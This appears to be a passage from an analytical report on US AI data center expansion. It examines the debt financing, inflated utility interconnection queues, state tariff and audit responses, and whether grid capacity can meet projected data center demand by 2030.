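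These falls are poor evidence that demand for AI is weakening, since all three big cloud businesses were growing faster than in the previous quarter or at rates they had rarely reached. Alphabet's advertising revenue had missed forecasts, and Amazon's holiday sales outlook was cautious. Investors seem to have objected more to the cost of growth than to a lack of it. Their opinion still affects what companies can build, because a lower share price means giving up more of the company to raise the same amount by selling stock. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

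Most of the outside money is debt. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' AI-related bond issuance will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, or around 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That equals about 40 percent of what the four biggest hyperscalers plan to spend this year. Their potential exposure is slightly more than $4 trillion when leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit lines are added to the hyperscalers' existing debt, EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reported.

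The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank worries that the same deals now link technology companies, lenders and investors across the world, so trouble in one place is more likely to spread. It doesn't forecast a crash, and it credits AI investment with supporting global growth. But its tone is more pessimistic than that of *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. That bulletin judged the risks to financial stability "moderate", though it already expected companies to rely more on debt and noted that share prices had risen far above what bond prices implied.

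US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that AI companies issue fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones because their long-term bonds compete with the government's, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* Medium-term debt would suit chips better, because the borrower would repay it before the chips were worthless. But companies would have to refinance sooner, possibly when investors were less willing to lend.

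Higher interest rates alone are unlikely to stop construction. In the break-even calculation, raising the cost of capital from 8 to 9 percent adds only $0.3 billion a year to the $9 billion that a gigawatt must earn, while losing one year of chip life adds $1.4 billion. A bigger danger is that lenders withdraw. A half-finished campus needs new money every quarter, and a neocloud that can't get it may have to stop work or sell. A hyperscaler could cut other spending or build more slowly.

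Investors who bought data centers as a safe asset would have less protection than they expected. Van Nieuwerburgh found that shares in data center property trusts used to move about half as much as the stock market and now move about as much. A pension fund that owns both technology shares and data centers is therefore likely to lose on both in the same month.

### Bigger than the railroads?

Van Nieuwerburgh expects the US buildout to cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. He projected 2.8 percent in his March draft, which also gives the averages for earlier booms.

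| US building boom | Years | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centers (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Telecommunications and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |

The AI figure is a forecast, while the others are actual spending. It works out to about $1.3 trillion a year, far above the roughly $800 billion that five hyperscalers will spend worldwide in 2026. Spending could come close to the forecast if it keeps accelerating. Fitzgerald thinks spending by four of them may reach $1 trillion in 2027. But spending could also fall well short if power, chips or credit run out.

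The comparison also mixes assets that last for decades with computing equipment that owners will have to buy again. AI spending on buildings and power connections alone would average around 1.2 percent of GDP, close to the share for electrification and half that for the railroads. Once 183 GW is running, replacing the computing equipment every five or six years would cost between $850 billion and $1 trillion a year at today's prices, not counting any new data centers.

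## How many of the planned data centers are real?

Developers will probably build only a tenth to a fifth of the data center capacity they have asked US utilities to connect. McKinsey is therefore right that long connection queues are poor evidence of a bubble. But projects with signed contracts or a good chance of starting soon are stronger evidence, and they too add up to more capacity than McKinsey expects by 2030.

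### Why one data center appears several times

When a developer asks several utilities to power the same project, the whole project enters several interconnection queues, the lists of projects waiting for a utility or grid operator to connect them. *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a study by the consulting firm London Economics International, describes this as a cheap, low-risk strategy because most applicants haven't signed a contract or committed much money.

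Other requests come from companies that don't plan to run a data center. They get control of land, apply for a connection and hope to sell the site to a richer company that will build on it. McKinsey still considers most projects good-faith efforts, even those without a tenant.

Suppose two companies each want one 500 MW campus. The first applies to four utilities and builds wherever it gets power soonest. The second waits to buy a site that already has a connection, and eight land developers are competing to sell it one.

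| Who applies | Requests | Capacity requested | Capacity built |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company, at four utilities | 4 | 2 GW | 0.5 GW |
| Eight land developers, with one site each | 8 | 4 GW | 0.5 GW, for the second company |
| Total | 12 | 6 GW | 1 GW |

The national total for planned data centers is six times too high, though nobody has lied. A forecaster could correct the total by dividing it by six, but that wouldn't help a utility with one request, because it will end up with either a 500 MW customer or no customer.

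Some utilities also have little reason to question the requests. According to London Economics International, a regulated utility that owns its power plants and lines expects to earn more when it builds more, so it benefits from a high forecast.

### Nine times what?

McKinsey reports that US queues for large power users are nine times the demand it expects by 2030, not counting off-grid projects. Contracted and high-confidence projects, which it expects to move forward within 12 months, come to twice that demand. McKinsey doesn't make clear whether it means IT load or total power demand.

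| Base | New demand by 2030 | All requests | Contracted and high-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT load | 84 GW | about 760 GW | about 170 GW |
| Total power | 120 GW | about 1,080 GW | about 240 GW |

The higher reading is more likely, although the title of McKinsey's exhibit refers only to "credible builds" and doesn't settle the question. Developers ask utilities for enough power to run the whole site. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers through official filings and satellite images, also counted more than 1,000 GW in US queues in June 2026. It had counted over 500 GW in December, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

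McKinsey compares the whole queue with demand in 2030, but some developers want power later than that, so a ninefold excess doesn't mean that eight out of nine projects are imaginary. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a forecasting study by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues for Texas's main grid operator, reports that planning and permits in the state typically take four to six years and construction another 1.5 to 2.5. Many projects that joined a queue in 2026 couldn't open by 2030 even if everything went well.

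It is more surprising that even the firmer projects exceed expected demand twofold. American Electric Power (AEP), which owns utilities in several states, had contracts with large customers for 84 GW in October 2026, up 22 percent, according to Howland's *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (2026). That is 70 percent of the power demand that McKinsey expects new data centers to add nationwide by 2030.

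Oversized connections may explain much of this excess. Rosenberg and colleagues obtained electricity readings from 54 Texas data centers. Among those with at least four and a half years of data, peak use leveled off at an average of 40 to 50 percent of the approved connection. If 240 GW of contracted and high-confidence projects followed the same pattern, all of them could be real and their peak use would still be 96 to 120 GW, close to McKinsey's forecast.

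However, the data centers with such long records opened by early 2021, before the AI boom, and the full sample includes cryptocurrency mines. An AI campus may use a larger share of its connection. McKinsey's 120 GW may also include reserve capacity that data centers won't normally draw. If so, oversizing would explain less of the gap.

### What happened in Ohio

AEP's Ohio utility tested how many developers would commit money to their requests. In 2023 it stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio because the transmission lines into the area were full. An AEP Ohio executive later testified that over 50 customers had asked about more than 30 GW of power for more than 90 sites. The executive described these as "inquiries and preliminary requests", POWER Magazine reported.

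State regulators approved a large-load tariff, a set of terms for very large customers, in July 2025. It covers new data centers and expansions of at least 25 MW. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* page lists the main terms:

- Before the utility studies a request, the developer must own, lease or hold an option on the site and pay a fee of $10,000 to $100,000.
- The contract lasts eight years after a ramp-up period of up to four years.
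- The customer pays for up to 85 percent of its contracted capacity, whether or not it uses the power.
- Unless it has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash, the customer must provide collateral or a guarantee worth half of all its minimum payments.
- A customer that cancels before its connection is ready, or delays by more than a year, repays everything the utility spent on construction for it.
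- After the ramp-up and five more years, the customer can leave by paying three years of minimum charges.

The owner of a 200 MW campus would have to pay for at least 170 MW each month once the campus reached full capacity. With a four-year ramp-up, the owner could leave after nine years at the earliest and would then owe three more years of minimum charges. Leaving then would cost about as much in minimum charges as staying for the full 12 years, so no developer would sign several such contracts for the same project.

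The requests shrank in two steps:

| Stage | Capacity | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries before the tariff | more than 30 GW | ask |
| Formal studies, September 2025 | 13.0 GW at 36 sites | control a site and pay the study fee |
| Signed contracts, February 2026 | 5.64 GW | accept the long-term payments and provide collateral |

The first step is the better evidence of speculation, because the maximum fee of $100,000 wouldn't have put off a developer with a site and the money to build a 200 MW AI campus, which costs $8.2 billion. Some serious developers had probably already gone elsewhere, though, because central Ohio had been closed to new data centers for two years.

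The second step is harder to interpret because the developers had just learned they would wait years for power. In a November 2025 letter, about two weeks before sending out contracts, AEP Ohio (2025) told them that none of the 13 GW could get power before about the end of 2031. All of it depended on a new high-voltage line from Indiana or something comparable. About 4.4 GW in central Ohio needed a further upgrade and would wait until at least 2033. A developer with a tenant and financing could reasonably have decided to build somewhere else.

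The results by area suggest that the wait wasn't the only reason developers left. Developers signed for 4,842 MW in central Ohio, or 49 percent of the capacity studied there, but only 800 MW, or 25 percent, elsewhere in AEP Ohio's territory, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Projects outside central Ohio all had the earlier connection date, so if the wait had been the only reason, a larger share of that capacity should have remained.

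McKinsey describes the whole change as an 81 percent reduction in AEP Ohio's pipeline. That overstates the tariff's effect because it counts early inquiries as applications. Starting from the 13 GW of formal applications, the reduction is 57 percent. Manufacturers in Ohio objected that AEP's figures had been inflated from the start, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

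The Ohio figures show that developers weren't willing to commit to most of the 30 GW on these terms, but not how much less the country will build. National demand stays the same when a developer withdraws a duplicate request or moves a real project to Indiana.

The 5.64 GW also excludes 12.2 GW that AEP Ohio had under contract before the tariff took effect. AEP has since added SB Energy's planned 10.4 GW Ohio data center to its list of contracted customers, and that campus is nearly twice the size of all the projects that remained after the first round combined.

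Contracts differ in how firmly they bind the customer. AEP (2025) told PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, that its forecast included only customers with signed agreements. Of the projects in the forecast through 2030, 77 percent had take-or-pay contracts, which require customers to pay for a minimum amount of power even if they don't use it. The other 23 percent had only letters of agreement. In Ohio, a customer that cancels under such a letter must repay construction costs but doesn't have to buy electricity.

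### Are utility forecasts too high as well?

Utilities know that many requests won't turn into data centers, so they discount them when they forecast demand. Two studies in 2025 concluded that the forecasts were still too high.

*Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a Grid Strategies study, added up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators submit to federal regulators. Together they projected peak demand growth of 166 GW in five years, about 90 GW of it from data centers. Market analysts expected much less. One estimate based on chip shipments was 65 GW by 2030, and Cleanview's list of projects scheduled to open before 2029 came to about 60 GW. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the utilities' total was probably about 25 GW too high.

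They also found that the forecasts implied an implausible load factor. Forecast growth in electricity use was so large relative to growth in peak demand that the new load would have to average 96 percent of its peak. Large data centers in Dominion's Virginia territory averaged 82 percent in 2024, and Duke Energy plans for 80 percent. For a campus that peaks at 200 MW, assuming 96 percent instead of 80 percent would raise forecast electricity use from 1.4 to 1.7 TWh a year. A utility that made this mistake might build plants designed to run constantly when it needed some that run only when demand is high.

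Data centers explain only part of the 96 percent. In New York, for example, electric heating adds demand in winter without raising the summer peak, which increases the calculated load factor.

London Economics International tested the forecasts against the supply of chips. It added up data center forecasts from a selection of US grid operators and utilities, estimated how much electricity each AI chip needs, and calculated how many chips the data centers would need. To fill them all, the United States would have to get 90 percent of the growth in the world's chip supply from 2025 to 2030, though it accounted for less than half of world demand at the time of the analysis. Half of the additional chips would fill only about 56 percent of the forecast capacity.

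This check is useful because developers can duplicate a request for power but not a chip. However, the result is sensitive to how fast chip production will grow and how much power future chips will use, both of which are uncertain. The study's sponsor, the Southern Environmental Law Center, also had an interest in the result because it is an advocacy group concerned about new gas plants and pipelines.

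Both studies are about a year old or older, and the chip estimate that Wilson and colleagues used dates from mid-2024. McKinsey now expects new data centers to need 120 GW by 2030, which would make the utilities' 90 GW too low. But the newer chip count by Smith and colleagues supports the older estimate of 65 GW. Their forecast implies that data centers will use 415 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, an average of 47 GW. At a load factor of 80 percent, the peak would be about 59 GW higher. On that evidence, the utilities' forecast still looks too high, though by much less than the queues.

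### Late, canceled or never likely

In spring 2026, several news outlets reported that half of the year's new US data centers would be late or canceled. The claim came from the research firm Sightline Climate, which put the share at 30 to 50 percent. According to TechSpot, Sightline counted 140 projects totaling at least 16 GW that were due to open by the end of the year, but only about 5 GW was under construction.

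Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say the headlines are wrong for two reasons. They say Sightline's list misses a lot of construction, since the two largest hyperscalers alone are building more than 5 GW for themselves. They also say most of the supposedly delayed projects were announcements that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. For example, one company announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with the first 300 MW due that year, but satellite images show no sign of construction. Taking that announcement literally would mean counting 300 MW as delayed. SemiAnalysis leaves such projects out of its near-term forecast. In six months, its estimate of what hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent, and its estimate for leased data centers by less than 5 percent.

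A stable forecast can still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis sells its data to investors. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) gives the firm's forecast for 2026 as 21 GW of new US capacity. That is about three times the record of 7.1 GW connected to the grid in a single year, though the forecast also includes data centers with their own power. If Sightline is right, only 8 to 11 GW of the projects on its list will open on time. The two firms therefore disagree about how much is being built, as well as how much of it is late.

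Goldman Sachs estimates that 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time, according to EPSA's *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026). This is closer to Sightline's estimate.

SemiAnalysis documents serious delays too. Oracle told investors in June that a campus in New Mexico would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it to be ready in 2029, because the gas pipeline for its on-site power has permit and land-rights problems. Utilities also cause delays. One might promise a developer 500 MW for 2027, then move the date to 2029 because transformers and other equipment aren't available.

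A late data center is a smaller risk to a power company than one that is never built. A company that builds a plant for the New Mexico campus may wait two years for its customer, but if it builds one for Data City, the customer may never come.

### Texas tries to clean up its queue

Texas has the most extreme queue. Interconnection requests to ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, rose from more than 410 GW in April 2026 to 438 GW in June (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By August they had reached an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Almost 90 percent of the June total was for data centers. ERCOT's record demand is 91.1 GW, set on July 22, 2026.

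SemiAnalysis classified 311 GW of the April requests as "phantom" data centers. Data centers made up about 87 percent of the queue, so its count leaves roughly 46 GW of credible ones. Rosenberg and colleagues reached a similar figure by checking individual projects and modeling where future ones would go. They expect ERCOT to have 42 GW of data centers in 2030, including about 10 GW that was already operating in 2025. They also concluded that a sample of 40 requests from a log of 244 included most of the viable projects in the log.

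The Dallas utility Oncor has requests for 293 GW from data centers and 19 GW from industry, although its system has never carried more than 33.3 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). Oncor submitted only 45 GW to ERCOT's new review process.

| Place | Requested | Signed, submitted or judged credible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (McKinsey, total power) | 1,080 GW | 120 GW | 11% |
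| Texas data centers (SemiAnalysis) | about 357 GW | about 46 GW | 13% |
| Oncor, all large customers | 312 GW | 45 GW | 14% |
| AEP Ohio, first round under the tariff | 30 GW | 5.6 GW | 19% |

These shares measure different things. Oncor's 45 GW includes 10 GW that is already connected, so its share of new projects may be lower. Still, four separate counts fall between 11 and 19 percent, which is fairly good evidence that most requested capacity won't appear by 2030. Power plants, which have their own queues, have a similar record. Developers built only 13 percent of the generating capacity that joined US queues between 2000 and 2020, according to Nexithon Technologies.

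Even companies that benefit from high expectations have become skeptical. According to Howland's *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (2026), James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, said in November that queues were overstated nationwide, "especially in ERCOT", and blamed speculation by developers.

Texas began screening requests under Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025. Large customers must show that they control their site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept rules on reducing their power use. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the law has slowed speculative filings, but the queue still grew by 36 GW between June and August 2026.

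In June 2026 Texas approved a new process in which ERCOT will study a first group of projects, called Batch Zero, together. Governor Greg Abbott interrupted the process on August 3 by pausing new data center connections and ordering an audit of every data center in the queue. Developers must disclose who owns and finances each project, how much water it will use and how it will affect the community. ERCOT could refuse to connect projects whose developers don't disclose this information, according to Patel (2026) in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*.

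The pause also affects developers who are ready to build. BloombergNEF warned that it could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). The 49.8 GW slightly exceeds the 46 GW that SemiAnalysis's figures imply is credible, so the audit may delay a large share of the real projects along with the phantom ones. By November, ERCOT had provisionally sorted Oncor's 45 GW into 24 GW of "base load", including the 10 GW already connected, and 21 GW that it still had to study. Projects can lose their place if the audit, due in December, finds that developers gave false information.

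On September 15, 2026, the House passed the Load Forecasting Enhancement Act, a bipartisan bill from Ohio Republican Troy Balderson to improve forecasts of electricity demand nationally. It still needed the Senate's approval. The Electric Power Supply Association (EPSA) supports the bill because better forecasts could separate real demand from duplicate requests. Its members build power plants with private money and lose it if customers don't appear. State rules can make duplicate requests expensive, but a utility in Ohio still has no easy way to find out whether the same developer has also applied in Texas.

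## Will the United States run short of power for data centers?

Parts of the United States will probably run short of power for new data centers before 2030, most likely in the mid-Atlantic. A national shortage as large as McKinsey predicts is less certain, because it would happen only if data centers grow very fast and most old power plants close on schedule.

### Adding up the gigawatts

McKinsey compares the generating capacity available for new demand by 2030 with the growth in demand.

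| Item | GW |
|---|---|
| Spare capacity today that operators can turn on when needed | +40 |
| New capacity that companies have committed to build | +100 |
| Coal and older gas plants that close | –50 to –75 |
| Growth in demand | –120 |
| Balance | –30 to –55 |

The sum is correct, but the answer changes easily. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Balance in 2030 |
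|---|---|
| No plants close | 20 GW surplus |
| Data centers grow as Smith and colleagues forecast | 6–31 GW surplus |
| New demand needs a 15 percent reserve | 48–73 GW short |
| Other electricity use grows too | 70–95 GW short |
| The grid has no spare capacity today | 70–95 GW short |

McKinsey's 120 GW of demand growth appears to cover only data centers, since the article elsewhere uses the same figure for data centers alone. If data centers cause 75 percent of all growth, total growth is 160 GW and the gap widens by 40 GW. This correction is rough because the 75 percent refers to a whole decade, and the share could differ in the first five years. The IEA forecasts slower growth in other uses, which would add about 24 GW on average by 2030 and make the gap 54 to 79 GW.

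The 40 GW of spare capacity is also doubtful. McKinsey defines it as capacity above the "steady load", but a grid must meet peak demand and keep plants in reserve. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis subtract both and find that the country has almost no spare capacity now and will have a deficit by 2027.

They are more optimistic about new supply, expecting the grid to gain about 15 GW of firm capacity a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. Firm capacity is the output a grid operator can count on when supplies are tight, so a solar farm contributes much less than its rated size. Five years at those rates would add nearly 90 GW. McKinsey's estimates of spare capacity and new plants, minus closures, come to 65 to 90 GW, so the two firms roughly agree on how much new demand the grid can serve.

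SemiAnalysis and McKinsey disagree much more about demand. SemiAnalysis expects developers to add 84 GW of data centers a year by 2030, while McKinsey expects 84 GW of new IT load over five years. The SemiAnalysis figure is almost 12 times the record for data center capacity connected to the US grid in one year, which makes it hard to believe even if many of the new sites generate their own power.

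The forecast by Smith and colleagues implies that data center demand at peak times will grow by about 59 GW, roughly half of McKinsey's figure. Adding 24 GW for other uses would leave the country between a 7 GW surplus and an 18 GW shortfall. The size of the shortage McKinsey projects therefore depends mostly on its data center forecast, which is near the top of the published range.

A popular comparison of growth rates overstates the risk of a power shortage because data centers took only about 5 percent of US grid capacity in 2025. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports the insurance broker Howden's calculation that the power supplied to data centers has grown by 19 percent a year since 2000 and US grid capacity by only 2 percent. Growth of 19 percent on a 5 percent share equals about 1 percent of the whole grid, which is less than the grid itself grew.

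### Enough power in the wrong place

A national total counts spare power in one state as if it could serve a data center in any other. Suppose one region has 20 GW to spare, another is 15 GW short, and the lines between them can carry 3 GW. The total shows a surplus of 5 GW, but the second region is still 12 GW short.

McKinsey did its analysis state by state for this reason. It expects the worst pressure in data center hubs such as northern Virginia, Phoenix, Louisiana and parts of Texas, and says that mid-Atlantic, Gulf and some midwestern states have almost no spare capacity left. The grid operator PJM has found the same problem inside its territory. In some emergencies, the lines into Dominion's Virginia territory and part of Maryland couldn't bring in enough power, according to PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), so a new plant in Illinois wouldn't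 fix the shortage.

In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (2026), Gillett argues that the country has enough electricity and that the constraint is connecting data centers and power plants to the grid. Grid operators must study how each new plant will change the flow of power, and they have a long backlog. The median plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Gillett is right that some projects are stuck behind less useful ones, but faster studies alone would not add generating capacity, and the PJM grid is short of that too.

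### What PJM's auction measures

PJM pays power companies in advance to be available in a future year. It forecasts the highest demand for that year and adds a reserve, so that it should run short no more than once in ten years. Power plant owners bid to supply capacity, and customers can bid to reduce their use. PJM accepts the cheapest bids first, and every successful bidder in an area gets the same price.

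PJM (2026) couldn't get enough capacity in its July 2026 auction, which covers the year beginning in June 2028, even at the highest price federal regulators allow. That price is $325 per megawatt per day, or about $119 million a year for 1 GW of reliable capacity. Total capacity was 6,831 MW below the requirement. PJM says this doesn't necessarily mean blackouts. It will have 14.7 percent more capacity than its expected peak demand, a thinner reserve than it wants. PJM reported that the reserve in the previous auction was 14.4 percent, 5.6 percentage points below the target.

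The price had been $28.92 for the year beginning in June 2024. It rose to $269.92 a year later and has been at the cap in all three auctions since, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report published by the state of New Jersey.

The July auction brought in only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to old ones, even though high prices should attract new plants. One reason is that the auction took place less than two years before the capacity had to be ready, and a new gas plant usually takes longer than that. Investors are also wary, according to the New Jersey report, because they don't know how many data centers will appear or how PJM will change its rules. In Howland's *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026), Julia Hoos of the consulting firm Aurora Energy says that the current system can't bring in new supply or persuade customers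 to cut their use.

PJM's shortage is a forecast, and much of it comes from data centers that don't exist yet. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the December 2025 auction's cost to data centers. About $6.2 billion of that was for data centers not yet built, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

PJM planned to fill the gap with a special purchase of about 6,800 MW. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large customers, and the purchase could now be as small as 630 MW, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). That would be a cut of about 90 percent in less than four months. The projects no longer in the forecasts may be delayed rather than canceled, in which case the shortage will return in a later year.

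State consumer advocates and the market monitor want PJM to go further. Howland reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (2026) that in November they asked PJM to delay its next regular auction, due in December, until it removes data centers from the forecast. They think holding the auction on schedule could needlessly cost customers billions of dollars and threaten reliability. PJM (2026) also plans a registry of large customers, which should make its forecasts more accurate.

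PJM's method for setting its reserve may also be at fault. Analysts at SemiAnalysis spent six months rebuilding the model PJM uses. In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its own model of the grid, so it benefits from the claim that PJM's is poor.

Texas has no such auction. Its grid operator, ERCOT, relies on high electricity prices when supply is tight to reward companies for building plants, and it has few connections to neighboring grids. Rosenberg and colleagues expect about 32 GW of new data centers there between 2025 and 2030, about a third of ERCOT's record demand. McKinsey thinks new transmission may be easier to build in Texas than elsewhere, but says equipment shortages are delaying both lines and plants. Much of the new supply in Texas also depends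 on the weather, so it is hard to count on in advance.

### Is NERC too pessimistic?

NERC, the grid reliability body, found in its latest ten-year assessment, published in January 2026, that 13 of 23 areas face an elevated or high risk of power shortages within five years, POWER Magazine reported. In an area with elevated risk, customers could lose power in extreme heat or cold. An area has high risk if it misses its official reserve target or can expect shortages more often than about one day in ten years. PJM, ERCOT, parts of the Pacific Northwest and MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, are all at high risk, according to Utility Dive.

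NERC expects peak summer demand to grow by 224 GW in ten years, mostly because of data centers, and peak winter demand by 246 GW. Robb (2026), testifying for NERC in March, said it was still possible to keep the grid reliable but "time is growing shorter."

Grid Strategies thinks NERC exaggerates the danger. In *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue that NERC counts too few of the plants that will probably open, counts too little of the power that regions can send each other, and includes too many data centers in its forecasts. Using data from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, they found that most regions would probably meet their reserve targets if NERC counted the new plants that are furthest along, according to RTO Insider's *Grid Strategies Calls NERC LTRA Too Pessimistic*.

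Four environmental groups commissioned the Grid Strategies review. They have an interest in its conclusion because warnings of a shortage can be used to argue for keeping coal plants open. In June 2026, the Department of Energy cited NERC's assessment in an order on the Centralia coal plant in Washington State. The state cited the review as evidence when it asked the department to reconsider.

The criticism about data centers is nevertheless persuasive, because utilities in PJM have since cut their own forecasts. The criticism about imports is weaker, because a neighboring region can send power during a local heat wave but may have none to spare when a cold front covers half the country.

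Larson's *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (2026) reports that NERC's outlook for summer 2026 was less worrying and put no region at high risk. According to Foley & Lardner's *The Power Grid Passed Its Report Card But Read the Fine Print*, several areas had lowered their demand forecasts because large customers were connecting more slowly than they had requested, though total peak demand still rose by more than 11 GW. This outlook is weak evidence about 2030, but it fits the pattern of data centers coming online late.

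At McKinsey's forecast rate of almost 30 GW a year, data centers alone would add nearly 300 GW in a decade, more than NERC expects from all uses combined. If Grid Strategies is right that NERC's demand forecast is too high, McKinsey's is even further off, unless a large share of the new data centers never use grid power.

### Old plants and private ones

The quickest way to close the gap is to keep old plants running. McKinsey expects many coal plants, which still produce 15 percent of US electricity, to close by 2030 as they pass the age of 65. It says utilities are extending the lives of old plants and reopening closed ones, but calls this "likely insufficient". Its own figures suggest, however, that the national gap would disappear if owners postponed 60 to 73 percent of the expected closures.

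Owners are also likely to postpone closing old plants, because a shortage raises the price they can charge for power. Forecasters who assume fixed closing dates will therefore tend to overestimate shortages. The drawbacks of keeping these plants open are pollution, repair costs and a greater chance of breakdowns. An old coal plant may also be far from the data centers that need its power.

Developers can instead generate power at the data center. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of power industry leaders, 65 percent of respondents expected some form of on-site power. Nearly 60 percent expected to have permanent on-site generation by 2030, even after a grid connection became available. Of those planning on-site power, 64 percent expected to rely on natural gas. Each respondent counts equally regardless of project size, so these percentages don't show how much power would be generated on site.

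SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028, and developers to buy more than 50 GW of power equipment a year by 2029. The big turbine makers, GE Vernova and Siemens, can't meet that demand, but SemiAnalysis says suppliers of smaller engines and fuel cells, such as Wärtsilä and Bloom Energy, have filled the gap more easily than many people feared. It also reports that leading developers are planning campuses with more than 5 GW of their own power in Texas, where permits for gas plants are easier to get.

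The national gap would close if on-site plants supplied between 25 and 46 percent of McKinsey's 120 GW. That share is plausible, though the plants would need more capacity than the demand they served. A campus without a grid connection needs its own spare generators in case some break down, while a grid shares its reserves among millions of customers.

Gas supply could be a bigger obstacle than equipment. McKinsey warns that competition for pipelines could delay gas plants both on the grid and at data centers, particularly where a site needs two pipelines in case one fails. Howden calculates that data centers would need about 110 GW of off-grid power by 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity at 5 percent, and considers on-site power on that scale unlikely.

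### Could data centers use less at peak times?

A grid needs its full capacity for only a small part of the year. If data centers used less power at those times, existing power plants could supply more data centers. McKinsey says operators have shown "little willingness" to do this because AI computing is worth far more than the electricity it uses.

A 1 GW campus needs about $9 billion a year in revenue to break even, or roughly $1,000 for every megawatt-hour it uses. The electricity costs about $80 per megawatt-hour, so an owner with a reliable connection would lose money by turning off chips just to save on power.

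An owner still waiting for a connection, however, should agree to occasional power cuts if that would bring the connection even a few weeks sooner. Giving up 1 percent of the year's computing would cost about $90 million, while sitting idle for a month would cost about $700 million. McKinsey likewise says that companies may choose "some power" over "no power".

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates how much new demand such cuts would make room for. It compares hourly demand on 22 large US grids with the highest demand each already serves. The grids could take on 76 GW of new load if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly electricity use, in cuts that averaged less than two hours. If they gave up 1 percent, the grids could take on 126 GW.

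Either amount is larger than McKinsey's gap, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The Duke study uses the plants that exist now, so closing 50 to 75 GW of them would remove much of the room it found. That room also overlaps with McKinsey's 40 GW of spare capacity. The study shows that brief cuts in power use can do a lot to ease a national shortage, but it doesn't check whether local lines could carry the extra power, so it can't show that a particular site in Virginia could connect.

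Early trials suggest that the cuts are technically possible. In 2025 the startup Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 GPUs in Phoenix by 25 percent for three hours by slowing or postponing less urgent work. That is weak evidence that a campus could do the same with hundreds of thousands of chips, some of them working in sync on a single training job. The same year Google agreed with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce AI work when their grids were strained. Those contracts are better evidence than a trial that a company is willing to make the cuts, though Google's competitors may not accept similar terms.

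Grid operators are also starting to require flexibility from data centers. Under PJM's "connect and manage" plan, data centers that don't arrange new supply would have to cut their use when demand is high, according to *PJM Reforms In Progress* (2026). In May 2026 the Department of Energy granted a PJM request to curtail data centers and other large users, Energy Central reported. Federal regulators have approved a service for large customers that accept interruptible power in the Southwest Power Pool, which operates the grid in much of the Great Plains, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

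Batteries could let a data center draw less power from the grid without slowing its computers. Halving the grid demand of a 200 MW campus for four hours would take batteries that store 400 megawatt-hours. Doing so for a three-day cold spell would take 7,200 megawatt-hours, 18 times as much. Batteries therefore suit a hot summer evening better than a long winter storm, which is a serious limitation if winter demand grows as fast as NERC expects. In a long emergency, a campus would have to burn fuel or stop some of its work.

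### What could slow construction?

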